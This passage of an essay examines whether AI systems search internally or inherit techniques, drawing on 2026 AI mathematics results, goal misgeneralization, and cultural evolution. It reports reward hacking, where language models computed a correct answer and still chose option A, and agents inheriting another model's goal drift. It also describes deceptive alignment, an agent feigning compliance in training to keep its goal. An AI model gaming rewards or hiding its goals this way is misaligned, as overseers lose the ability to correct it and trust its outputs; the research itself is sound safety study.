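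After the manuscripts were ready, the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 45% of the October papers also came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A model can also use Lean while working on a proof, by proposing a step and trying another if Lean rejects it. In the wheel experiment, the track gave this kind of feedback. Lean's check is more reliable than a timed run, but it shows only whether a step is valid, and a valid step may not help complete the proof.

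In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof describes a vortex in which they break down. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a group of AI agents produced the proof and that OpenAI verified it in Lean. If the agents tried different approaches and passed along the most promising, that was outer search. But they could also have divided up the work on a single approach, and it isn't clear from the announcement which they did.

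A smaller problem from earlier in the year is much better documented. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent weeks on a puzzle about a three-dimensional grid with arrows leading from each point to its neighbours. He wanted a general rule for dividing the arrows into closed tours that each visit every point once. His friend Filip Stappers gave the puzzle to Claude Opus 4.6, which worked through 31 explorations in about an hour, including brute-force searches and a family of patterns it called "serpentine". Claude abandoned the approaches that failed and eventually found a rule for grids of odd size, which Knuth then proved correct.

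Claude searched outside the model, generating and rejecting candidates in its notes and in the programs it ran. Stappers had to remind it repeatedly to record its progress. We don't know whether it also compared other ideas internally before writing any of them down, and newer models can do a good deal of reasoning without visible text.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis, if true, would tightly limit how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value.

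In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the known minimum proportion of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company said the result drew on decades of earlier research and that it did not expect the same techniques to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026), the model wrote 31 million tokens, or about 23 million words at a typical three words for every four tokens. Very little of this can have ended up in the paper, so most of it was probably working, including failed attempts, which makes it likely that the model searched in writing.

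On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as Lean code, without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts its length at more than 250,000 pages. Two organizations that support Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

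The best evidence of how Claude and Alpöge found the proof is Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that resolved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing another function that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeated ones as often as they occur. If it has a tenfold zero at every solution of the equation, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

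At a repeated zero, a function's derivatives are also zero, which is how one recognizes it. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so mathematicians had no direct way to apply the argument to the original hypothesis. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a situation where those ideas might apply. There, the two of them considered chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would correspond to one repetition of a zero.

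For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or about 1,000 for a sum up to one million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians and wrote that Claude had made tens of comparable contributions.

The proof therefore drew heavily on earlier work, including Stepanov's strategy and the theory of theta lifts, though Alpöge calls some of the ideas in the simplified setting new. His timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's argument, and ends on November 16 with a more general form of the hypothesis. Within six weeks, one company's AI result had been used to produce another's, which is very fast for cumulative culture.

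These are a co-discoverer's judgments. Other mathematicians can trust the result because a computer has checked the code, but they can't tell from the check which ideas are new. That will be easier to judge once somebody has extracted a readable argument from the 17 million lines. Alpöge himself expects people to simplify the proof a great deal.

The proof also does not fully fit a forecast the mathematician Terence Tao made in June, that people would do the creative parts of large projects and AI would do most of the technical work (Willison, 2026). Alpöge says that he chose the direction, but that Claude contributed decisive ideas near the end as well as technical work.

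In his note, he reports that Claude suggested √X, but not whether it considered other lengths first. Claude could have compared several in its written reasoning, compared them internally, or gone straight to √X because something similar works in Stepanov's setting. The finished Lean code contains only the steps that passed, so we can't tell from it which of these happened. The person and the model worked through a series of ideas over several weeks, so part of the search took place in the exchange between them.

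### Elliptic curves of high rank

The division of labour is much clearer in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as

y² = x³ + ax + b

where a and b are fixed numbers. Number theorists want to find the curve's rational points, which are solutions where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. Known points can be used to make new ones. The curve y² = x³ − 2, for example, contains the point (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The straight line that touches the curve at this point meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), which is another rational point. Repeating such steps produces infinitely many.

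The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to get all the rational points in this way, with at most finitely many exceptions. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and higher ranks quickly become rare. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

| Year | Rank at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Noam Elkies |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
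| August 2026 | 30, then 31 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to beat a record that had taken mathematicians years. People have since used AI to find thousands of curves with rank at least 30 or 31, and a team at the University of Sydney has found one with rank at least 32.

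According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new curves come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. He started with a surface (a two-dimensional set of solutions) that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves. On a suitable surface, nearly every slice gets a set of independent points from the surface. These points give the slices a substantial rank, and a few slices have extra independent points that raise it further.

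The search then goes roughly as follows:

1. A program generates slices of the surface, each of which is an elliptic curve.
2. It gives each curve a quick score. The usual method is to count the curve's solutions in the arithmetic of remainders for many small primes, because curves of high rank tend to have more of them.
3. It looks for rational points on the curves with the best scores and checks how many are independent.

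This is a very pure form of outer search, since the generator, the scoring rule and the final test are all outside the model. Li, a chip engineer and amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have searched about 10¹⁹ curves. A computer testing a billion curves per second would need more than 300 years to search that many. They have found three curves with rank at least 32.

Even 10¹⁹ curves would be far too few without the technique. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), who posted the first of these three curves on a mathematicians' social network, its equation has one coefficient of 71 digits and another of 106. More than 10¹⁷⁶ pairs of numbers have these lengths. The searchers used Elkies's surface to choose which tiny fraction of them to try.

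Checking the result is easy by comparison. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page kept by the mathematician Andrej Dujella, lists 32 points on the curve. Anyone can check that the points satisfy the equation and calculate that none of them follows from the others, which shows that the rank is at least 32. The rank is exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold for this curve.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, included the search for a curve of rank 30 in its collection of open problems for AI. In the problem description in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, Epoch AI hoped that if an AI solved the problem, it would do so through a useful new idea. Claude solved it, and Epoch AI marked it as solved, but no such idea has come to light. Dujella told Quanta Magazine that AI now takes a real part in the search, but that the geometric object behind the records was "constructed by a human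 two decades ago".

Lewis Combes, one of the Sydney team, had half expected the August records to be advertisements for an unpublished method that could produce ever higher ranks. New records would then have followed every week, but they didn't. His colleague Blair Butler thinks it will take a new idea to decide whether ranks have a limit.

Some of the mathematics in the search was less than 20 years old. Elkies's surface had long been the only one known to be useful for finding such curves, but starting in August, Li found several others that work about as well. Quanta Magazine does not describe how he found them or how much AI contributed. Finding new surfaces of a known kind extends the existing technique, much as the Greenland hunters refined the kayak rudder.

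The episode is evidence against treating a task's difficulty as a sign of internal search. An inherited technique and an enormous outer search were evidently enough for rank 30, although Epoch AI had good reason to think it would require an original idea, since human experts had raised the record by only one in 18 years. Claude may have compared several ways of organizing the computation, internally or in writing, but nothing in the records suggests that it had to search internally for a new method.

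### Work without a reliable test

Computers can check a candidate curve or a step in Lean, but models have done less well at the many tasks that computers can't check. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye describe giving AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judging the results by the standards they apply to people. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% of the required standard.

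*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results from November, when newer models took part. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

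When the models relied on a first attempt, they did little searching among complete alternatives in writing, but they may have weighed several ideas internally before writing the first one down. Reusing ideas is also weaker evidence than it seems. The elliptic-curve searchers also reused an idea, with great success, but they had 10¹⁹ candidates and a reliable way to rank them.

In Hong's study, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests why they may lack such a ranking in research. If a model's judgment of its drafts is no better than chance, choosing one of five drafts will give the same average quality as writing one. If it favours the wrong features, the choice can make the result worse. More search would then help little until the model, or someone else, could tell which draft was better.

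This may be why the advances in mathematics have not carried over evenly to other research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A research plan is hard to test because people may have to carry it out for months before they learn whether it was good.

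## An agent that learned to follow an expert

A system that got all its skill by copying, and never compared alternatives internally, would not be a mesa-optimizer, so it would have no mesa-objective to differ from what its designers wanted. That does not necessarily make it safer. In one of the best-known counterexamples, an agent learned to copy an expert and kept copying when its partner was wrong.

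### Learning to follow

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained the agent at Google DeepMind and described how they did it in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). The agent moves through a simulated landscape with bumps, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a repeating order, which it isn't told and which changes from one episode to the next. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses a point for each wrong one.

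The reverse of the correct order also counts as correct, so with n spheres a random guess is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!. That is one in three with four spheres, one in 12 with five and one in 60 with six.

During training, the agent often had a partner, a simple program that the researchers had given the correct order. They rewarded the agent only for the spheres it entered, not for staying near the partner, but following the partner increased its reward because the partner's path revealed the order. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains why the order had to be hidden. If the agent could see everything that determined its reward and could learn a separate response to every situation, the partner's behaviour would give it no further information, and reinforcement learning would not teach the agent to copy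 the partner.

The agent also needed a memory and an extra training task, predicting where its partner was, which made it pay attention to the partner. Agents that lacked either of these scored zero, as did agents that trained alone, which learned to avoid the spheres altogether. The researchers also made the partner disappear and reappear at random, so that remembering the route helped the agent.

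They measured copying by comparing the agent's scores with and without the expert:

copying = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) / E

where the symbols have these meanings:

- E is the expert's score.
- A_full is the agent's score when the expert stays for the whole episode.
- A_half is its score when the expert leaves halfway through.
- A_solo is its score when the expert is never there.

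An agent that can only follow the expert does as well as the expert while the expert is present and scores nothing otherwise, so it gets 0.75 overall. An agent that also remembers the route perfectly gets 1, and one that gains nothing from the expert gets 0.

During training in a small, empty world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75, then to nearly 1, and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By the end, the agent was trying out different orders of entering the spheres for itself and using the correct one more efficiently than its partner did. The agent conducts this search by entering spheres and seeing what happens. It is unknown whether it also compares orders internally.

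In the main version of the experiment, the agent never reached this independent stage. The researchers made the landscapes harder whenever copying went well, which kept the measure between 0.75 and 0.85 during training. In 1,000 trials where the partner demonstrated one of the two correct directions, the resulting agent chose the same direction in every cycle it completed.

### Following the wrong partner

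In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the partner, kept losing points, and did far worse than a random policy.

Following a partner can be worse than moving at random. Suppose the correct order is red, blue, green, yellow, purple. A partner that goes from red to green, purple, blue and yellow, and then back to red, makes a mistake at every step, and so does any agent that follows it. An agent that moved at random would enter fewer spheres and get some of them right. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that their agent even repeated an incorrect route after the partner had gone.

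Shah and colleagues contrast this with flipping the agent's view upside down. The agent then gets stuck, which is a failure of capability. With the wrong partner, it still gets around obstacles and enters spheres skilfully, but it pursues the wrong goal. The researchers call only the second kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Ideally, the agent would have noticed that it was losing points and looked for another order.

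The reward was correct throughout, but every partner in training knew the order, so following the partner earned as much reward as working out the order. Similarly, in Hubinger and colleagues' imaginary maze, heading for red things earned as much as heading for doors. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a discussion of the 2022 paper, notes that this failure arose without deliberate effort, unlike some of the paper's other examples. The agent came from a project on imitation.

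A rule such as "go where the partner goes, and repeat the route when it leaves" is enough to explain the behaviour. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by what a system does in new situations, so a system can show it without searching or representing a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that a system's behaviour appears to optimize its "behavioral objective", and even a bottle cap has one.

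This doesn't prove that the agent never searches. Bhoopchand and colleagues examined its memory and found one neuron that signalled whether the partner was present and another that was active while the agent was inside a sphere. Neither finding shows how the agent gets around obstacles, which it could do by comparing routes. But comparing routes to the next sphere would not have caused this failure, because the agent went wrong by relying on its partner for which sphere came next.

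One remedy is to train the agent with a variety of partners, including bad ones. Bhoopchand and colleagues expect it would then learn when to copy and when to explore. But bad partners may have to be fairly common in training. Suppose an agent that always follows scores 10 with a good partner and −10 with a bad one, while an agent that checks its partner scores 9.9 with a good partner and 8 with a bad one. If one partner in 1,000 is bad, following averages 9.98 and checking averages 9.90, so training on the average score favours always following.

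*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its largest shortfall from the best possible score, instead of its average shortfall. If the best possible score is 10 with either partner, the follower's largest shortfall is 20 and the checker's is 2, so this method favours checking. Early results were promising, but the training techniques available in 2025 could not prevent every case of goal misgeneralization. They also help only if the training environment can generate a bad partner.

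### Shortcuts and bad examples in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) deliberately produced a similar failure in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions where the correct answer was always option A. Wrong answers never earned the reward, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

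They then tested the models with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A on 94% of questions, up from 26%. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. After further training with shuffled options, some models recovered and others still favoured A, especially on questions from other subjects.

Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. Qwen2.5-3B did so on 19% of questions according to a check that compared numbers, and on 66% according to another language model that judged the reasoning. These estimates are too far apart to establish how common this was, but in some cases the model could clearly still do the math and used a simple heuristic to choose its answer.

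Always choosing A is a much cruder habit than following a partner around obstacles. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to following a bad partner. They used a simulated stock market from *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), where an agent is told to maximize profit while other people send it messages pressing it to reduce emissions. When working alone for 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly.

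The researchers then let each model take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted towards buying low-emission stocks. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when acting alone, generally continued the drift. Some other models seemed to recognize the right goal but did not return to it fully. Across the stock-market tests, only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient. A record of another model's behaviour was therefore enough to redirect some agents that had a written statement of their goal. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the results do not show how newer ones behave. It is also unclear what in the models' training caused the drift, so this is a looser parallel to the sphere agent than the multiple-choice experiment.

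### Does search make failures worse?

In his post *malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett argued that a system without internal search could become capable enough to do serious harm. A sceptic can reasonably say that it never could, since the sphere agent only lost points in a game. Barnett imagined a lunar lander that, like the agent in the maze, learns to head for red because every landing pad in training is red. The lander only follows rules, such as how hard to fire each thruster when the red ground is to the left, but it would still guide itself competently into a red crater.

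Barnett thought that a far more capable system could work in the same way. Its rules could call very powerful subroutines, some of which might search for things like the fastest route to Paris, but the failure could still come from the rule that chose the destination. Hubinger replied that such a system is an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation. He also thought, though he was quite uncertain, that a system probably needs optimization for its capabilities to be robust enough to pose a serious risk. They disagreed partly about what to call such a system, but Barnett's inclusion of subroutines that search also suggests that a very capable system might need to search somewhere.

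Rohin Shah, commenting on the 2019 paper, thought that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another commenter described an apparent counterexample, a game in which a player adds A or B to a string ten times. After each addition, a standard scrambling function replaces the string with an unpredictable one. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, begins with a 1. No simple rule should win much more than half the time, but a player that can compute the results can find a winning sequence after trying about two on average. Shah agreed and said he had meant realistic tasks, though he did not yet know how to define them.

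Ivan Vendrov argued that gradient descent does not favour search, because search uses up computation. He also suggested that, at a given level of capability, systems that search are more dangerous because they are more brittle and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. He presented this as an intuition and allowed that, at very high levels of capability, either kind of system could be lethal.

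The intuition has some statistical support. Suppose a system rates many equally good plans, and its ratings contain random, normally distributed errors. On average, the plan it rates highest out of ten will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. With a million plans, the figure is about 4.9. A system that compares more plans is therefore more likely to pick one it badly overrates, while a heuristic that never generates those plans can't choose them.

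In chess, however, Stockfish's search coped better with shuffled starting pieces than the network trained on its moves did. Search helped because Stockfish's goal, winning, was still the right one. The sphere agent would also have done better if it had compared following its partner with trying another order, as long as it judged both by the points they earned. Vendrov's claim is most plausible when the standard a system uses to compare options is wrong.

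Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* why greater skill can make things worse in that case. If a system plans with a biased idea of what is rewarding, a more accurate model of the world helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently. The same applies to the agent that followed its partner, which would have lost fewer points if it had been worse at keeping up.

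Shah expected many capable systems to fit neither description. He thought they might have broad abilities that they could use in fairly new areas, without a clean division between an objective and the capabilities that serve it. People are his main example. Someone may want a family and later decide to devote her life to public service, and it is hard to say what single objective she was pursuing all along. He said such systems could be more dangerous than the mesa-optimizers of the 2019 paper, because their objectives might change, or safer, because people might persuade them to adopt goals like ours.

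The Sokoban network gives some support to Shah's expectation, though it is far less capable than the systems he had in mind. It compares routes but has no separate objective that someone could replace. That is weak evidence about whether a more capable system built this way would be safer.

### Which safety arguments need search

Goal misgeneralization can happen without internal search, and a skilled follower can do great damage if it follows the wrong person or system. But the damage is limited by what its partner shows it. Without a partner, the sphere agent could not solve its task. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly worried about a system that can immediately optimize its actions in a new situation. If such a system had the goal of visiting the spheres in the wrong order, removing its partner would not stop it, and it could look for a way around any wall people built.

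This worry requires search, but the search doesn't have to be internal. Suppose a language model only proposes plans that resemble ones it has read, and a program around it generates thousands of these plans and carries out the highest-rated one. Together they could arrive at an extreme plan even if the model itself compared nothing. People would have a better chance of catching that plan than if the search were internal, because they could read the plans and the ratings.

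Deceptive alignment depends more on what happens inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs five times and is trained only during the first two runs. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first run, training will change its goal, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it will keep its goal and reach B in the other three.

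To go to A for this reason, the agent must care about later runs, know that training is selecting for A, expect the threat of modification to end, and work out that going to A now will serve its goal later. An agent that just follows an expert or a set of simple rules has no such reason to pretend.

It could still show the same pattern of behaviour. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model two ways of responding to quiz questions. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model had not lost the ability to answer them, but refused because training had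 selected Alice's way of responding.

A system can therefore do well in training and badly elsewhere without planning to deceive anyone. But the researchers had to build this pattern in beforehand, so the experiment shows that it is possible and gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce it. The argument that a system would develop this behaviour by itself, and then look for the right moment to stop cooperating, still depends on the system being able to reason about the consequences of its actions.

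Some proposed safeguards depend on search too. Penalizing slow computation might discourage mesa-optimizers, but it would not stop an agent from learning to follow. Barnett argued that tools designed to find a system's objective would fail on one that runs on rules and has no such objective. Hubinger thought that people could read a fixed set of rules fairly easily, and worried more about systems whose objectives and searches keep changing each other. Pairing the sphere agent with a bad partner revealed the problem without looking inside the agent, but somebody had to think of that test.

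## Where human culture and trained networks are alike and where they differ

In each of the eight cases, somebody or something proposed solutions and selected among them, but often it was not the learner.

| Case | Who or what generated candidates | Who or what selected among them | What the learner took over | What happened in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza bow makers | Probably earlier makers | Probably people who copied the bows that shot well | Designs and customary ways of making them | Nobody tested unfamiliar bows; trackers worked out each trail afresh |
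| Wheel experiment | Participants, with fairly good hunches | Participants, using measured speeds | Two wheels and their speeds, sometimes with a theory | A partial theory lowered scores on the property it left out |
| Sorting experiment | Mostly the first participants | Learners, who could often choose successful teachers | A procedure | The procedure sorted starting orders nobody had seen |
| Chess networks | A search program, and perhaps the network on a small scale | The search program, and perhaps the network | Estimates or move preferences, without the lines behind them | Knowledge of legal moves carried over well, judgement less well |
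| Sokoban networks | The network | The network, through competition between routes | No solutions | The network solved unseen levels but lost track of very long routes |
| Language models trained on human writing | Mostly people; the model proposed some rhymes | Mostly people | Many results and some of the steps behind them | Memorized facts worked in unrelated subjects |
| Language models on long tasks | Specialists, models and programs | Specialists, automatic checks and sometimes the model | Written skills and known techniques | Results were strong where a computer could test them and weaker elsewhere |
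| Agent that followed an expert | Nobody, since the researchers gave the partner the order | Nobody, though training rewarded following | The partner's route | The agent followed a bad partner and kept losing points |

Only the Sokoban network learned without anyone else's solutions, and it is also the network in which researchers have found the clearest comparison of alternatives. This is weak evidence that inheritance keeps search from developing, because it is a single case. Researchers can also find routes across a board in a network much more easily than half-considered approaches to a mathematical problem. The chess networks learned to look ahead too, although their training had already supplied them with the results of a search.

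What the learner inherits seems to matter more for new situations. People who learned gnome sort inherited a rule that responds to each comparison, so it worked on any starting order. The agent that followed an expert inherited a route, which was worse than having no route once the partner was wrong. An inherited procedure can be flexible without search, but only in situations that its rule fits.

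### Adding inheritance to the toy model

In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, training effort goes partly to tuning a system in advance and partly to giving it the ability to search. The model has no term for inheritance. Adding one helps to show what the objection from culture can establish, though this extension is only an illustration and is not theirs.

Suppose that techniques taken over from others supply h bits of optimization in each situation where they apply. The total for that situation is then

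(P − f(x)) / N + x + h

where, as before, P is the base optimizer's power in bits, N is the number of different situations, x is the number of bits the system supplies by searching, and f(x) is the cost of giving it that ability.

As in the earlier example, let P be 1,000, f(x) be x² and N be 40. Suppose also that the task needs 35 bits and inheritance, where it applies, supplies 10 bits.

| System | Bits where inheritance applies | Bits where it does not |
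|---|---|---|
| No search (x = 0) | 35 | 25 |
| Search (x = 20) | 45 | 35 |

Without inheritance, only x = 20 reaches the 35 bits the task requires. With ten inherited bits, a system that never searches also succeeds. But where the inherited techniques don't apply, that system falls ten bits short, while the system that searches still succeeds.

The best x is 20 with or without inheritance. Each further bit of search uses up about x/20 bits of tuning, so the loss equals the gain at x = 20, whatever the value of h. In this model, inherited technique can remove the need for search on a given task, but it doesn't stop training from favouring search.

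That result assumes that training always rewards extra bits. On some tasks, the system either succeeds or fails, and bits beyond 35 add no reward. With inheritance, every x from 0 to the limit of 31.6 would then get the same reward, and even a slight penalty on running time would favour no search.

The result also assumes that inheritance and search supply different bits. A commenter on the 2019 paper complained that a searcher has to build in what it already knows, or it will repeat the base optimizer's work. If search only rediscovered what the system had inherited, the system would get the larger of x and h instead of their sum. Searching and not searching would then tie at 35 bits, and with 11 inherited bits, not searching would do better.

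Inheritance can also make search more attractive. A chess teacher who tells her pupils how to compare moves passes on a way of searching, which makes f(x) smaller. If f(x) were x²/2, the best x would double to 40. Whether inheritance replaces search therefore depends largely on whether it supplies what search would otherwise have to find.

### Inherited concepts and individual search

*Searching for Search*, an essay about how to look for search inside language models, measures search by how far it narrows the possibilities, so picking one candidate out of 2ᴺ takes N bits. Some of those bits come from a better way of describing the problem. For example, chess masters remember positions from real games well because they treat familiar groups of pieces as single units, an advantage they lose when the pieces are placed at random.

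Players also think in terms of pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. Most learned the concept from a teacher or a book. Suppose looking for pins cuts 1,024 possible lines to 32. The inherited concept has then supplied five of the ten bits needed to pick one line, and the player still has to supply the other five by comparing the remaining 32.

People can also fall back on search when what they know stops working. One participant in the discussion of the 2019 paper described a child learning logic puzzles. In a new game, she made many random attempts on the board and backtracked when they failed. With practice, she recognized solutions earlier, sometimes immediately. When the puzzles became harder, she returned to trial and error. The participant often did the same mentally.

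This is amortization within one person, but the child kept the ability to search after she no longer needed it. A network trained on a search program's answers may never have had that ability. The chess network that did poorly with shuffled starting positions could not run Stockfish when its own evaluations were wrong.

Human culture has therefore always involved minds that could search. Boyd and colleagues have a good explanation of how designs improve without much understanding, but nobody can observe a human population in which no one can compare plans, so we can't tell from human history how far people would have got by copying alone. Natural selection produced the eye without any individual comparing designs, so outer search can evidently achieve a great deal, although it took an enormous number of trials.

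### One attempt or many generations

Someone with a new problem may get only one try. If one variation in 1,000 works and 1,000 people each try one at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and everyone else can then copy the success. A single system with one try has a 0.1% chance. To do better, it has to reject bad variations before it acts, and an obvious way to do that is to compare them in a model of the world.

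Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argued that training favours systems that can plan for a wide range of goals. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, added that agents often face situations for which they could not have memorized even a nearly correct response, and that if failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards a general ability to solve problems. Wentworth accepted this point as important.

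Having only one attempt is a serious difficulty for anyone who expects inherited technique to be enough, but it is also hard for people who can search internally. The men on Franklin's expedition could all compare plans, and none of them survived. The Netsilik techniques that would have helped them came from a great many earlier attempts. Internal search reduces the number of trials a person needs only if she can predict what her plans will do, and Franklin's men probably could not have predicted how a seal behaves under the ice.

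Training also gives a network many attempts before failure matters. A robot can fall a million times in simulation. The pressure Ruthenis described acts on the network during those attempts if the simulated situations vary enough. It is weaker if they are all similar, even if the real task turns out to be very different.

### Was culture a special feature of human evolution?

The time it takes to accumulate technique is central to a dispute about what human history implies for AI. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. They often cite humans, whose abilities grew very quickly although their brains hardly changed.

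Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this growth had a cause specific to evolution. In most species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only a slight change in the population's genes carries over. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

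This calculation is rough because it counts one adjustment in a brain as equal to one genetic step, but it explains why even transmission that lost much of what people had learned could have mattered so much. On Pope's account, humans got around a bottleneck that AI development never had. No sensible developer would run billions of learning steps inside each system, delete it, and then make one small adjustment to the next. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model directly.

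Pope still considered very fast AI progress possible, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new data that gave them useful abilities. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the start of human culture, and easier to study in advance. Vendrov had also pointed out in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that future training might introduce a bottleneck of its own, for example if developers spread the work over many machines with slow connections.

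Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Pope had the history wrong. Other animals also pass on what they learn, through teaching and imitation, for example. If passing more information to the young had been an easy gain, it would probably have evolved long before humans. Kulveit thought the decisive event might have been the start of cultural evolution, a second search that runs across many brains at once and continues after they die, and not just an increase in how much parents pass on to their children.

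He illustrated the difference with an imaginary world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. For ages, people there might have had enough memory to hold the string without knowing what it was. Their abilities would jump when somebody stumbled on it. Symbolic language may have been a discovery of this kind.

Pope answered that other animals' channels for passing on know-how were full, so each generation gained only a fixed advantage beyond what its genes provided, while human culture could keep growing. Kulveit doubted that the channels were full. He thought it more likely that, for most animals, passing on more was not worthwhile. Neither had measurements that could settle this.

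On both accounts, much of the search that produced human technique happened outside the individual. They differ on whether AI systems could start a similar process. If Kulveit is right, a population of AI agents that read one another's results, keep the good ones and build on them might improve very quickly even if each agent did little internal search. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude completed a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that drew on a result another company's AI had produced about six weeks earlier. This hints at such a process, although a mathematician chose the direction.

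Kulveit's account also complicates the use of humans as an example of mesa-optimization. He considers genetic evolution and the brain a reasonably good analogy for a base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer, but says the relation between brains and cultural evolution is very different. People both carry out cultural evolution and learn from it, whereas a network does not carry out the gradient descent that trains it.

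In the discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, another commenter suggested that AI might still get a boost like the one culture gave humans. The commenter argued that much cultural evolution worked without understanding, but that science requires at least some people to understand deeply what they are doing. An AI system that reached that level of understanding might suddenly learn much more from text it had already read. By this argument, even a very large body of inherited knowledge is of limited use until somebody can reason about it.

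### The feedback behind inherited techniques

A search across many brains preserves good techniques only if people can tell which ones are good. In the same discussion, Pope said that a system can improve itself in a field only if it judges its outputs better than it produces them. It can then generate many outputs, score them and train on the best. It can keep improving until it reaches the limit of its judgement, which may also improve along the way. Chess and mathematics meet this condition because checking a win or a proof is easier than finding one.

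The condition applies to copying too. A hunter can see how far an arrow flies, but physicians could not easily see whether bleeding helped, because many patients would have recovered anyway. This is partly why the practice lasted for centuries. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%. A healer who tries each on ten people will see the worse treatment do better about a quarter of the time. With 100 people each, this happens about 7% of the time. Before people kept good records, few healers could have compared that many cases.

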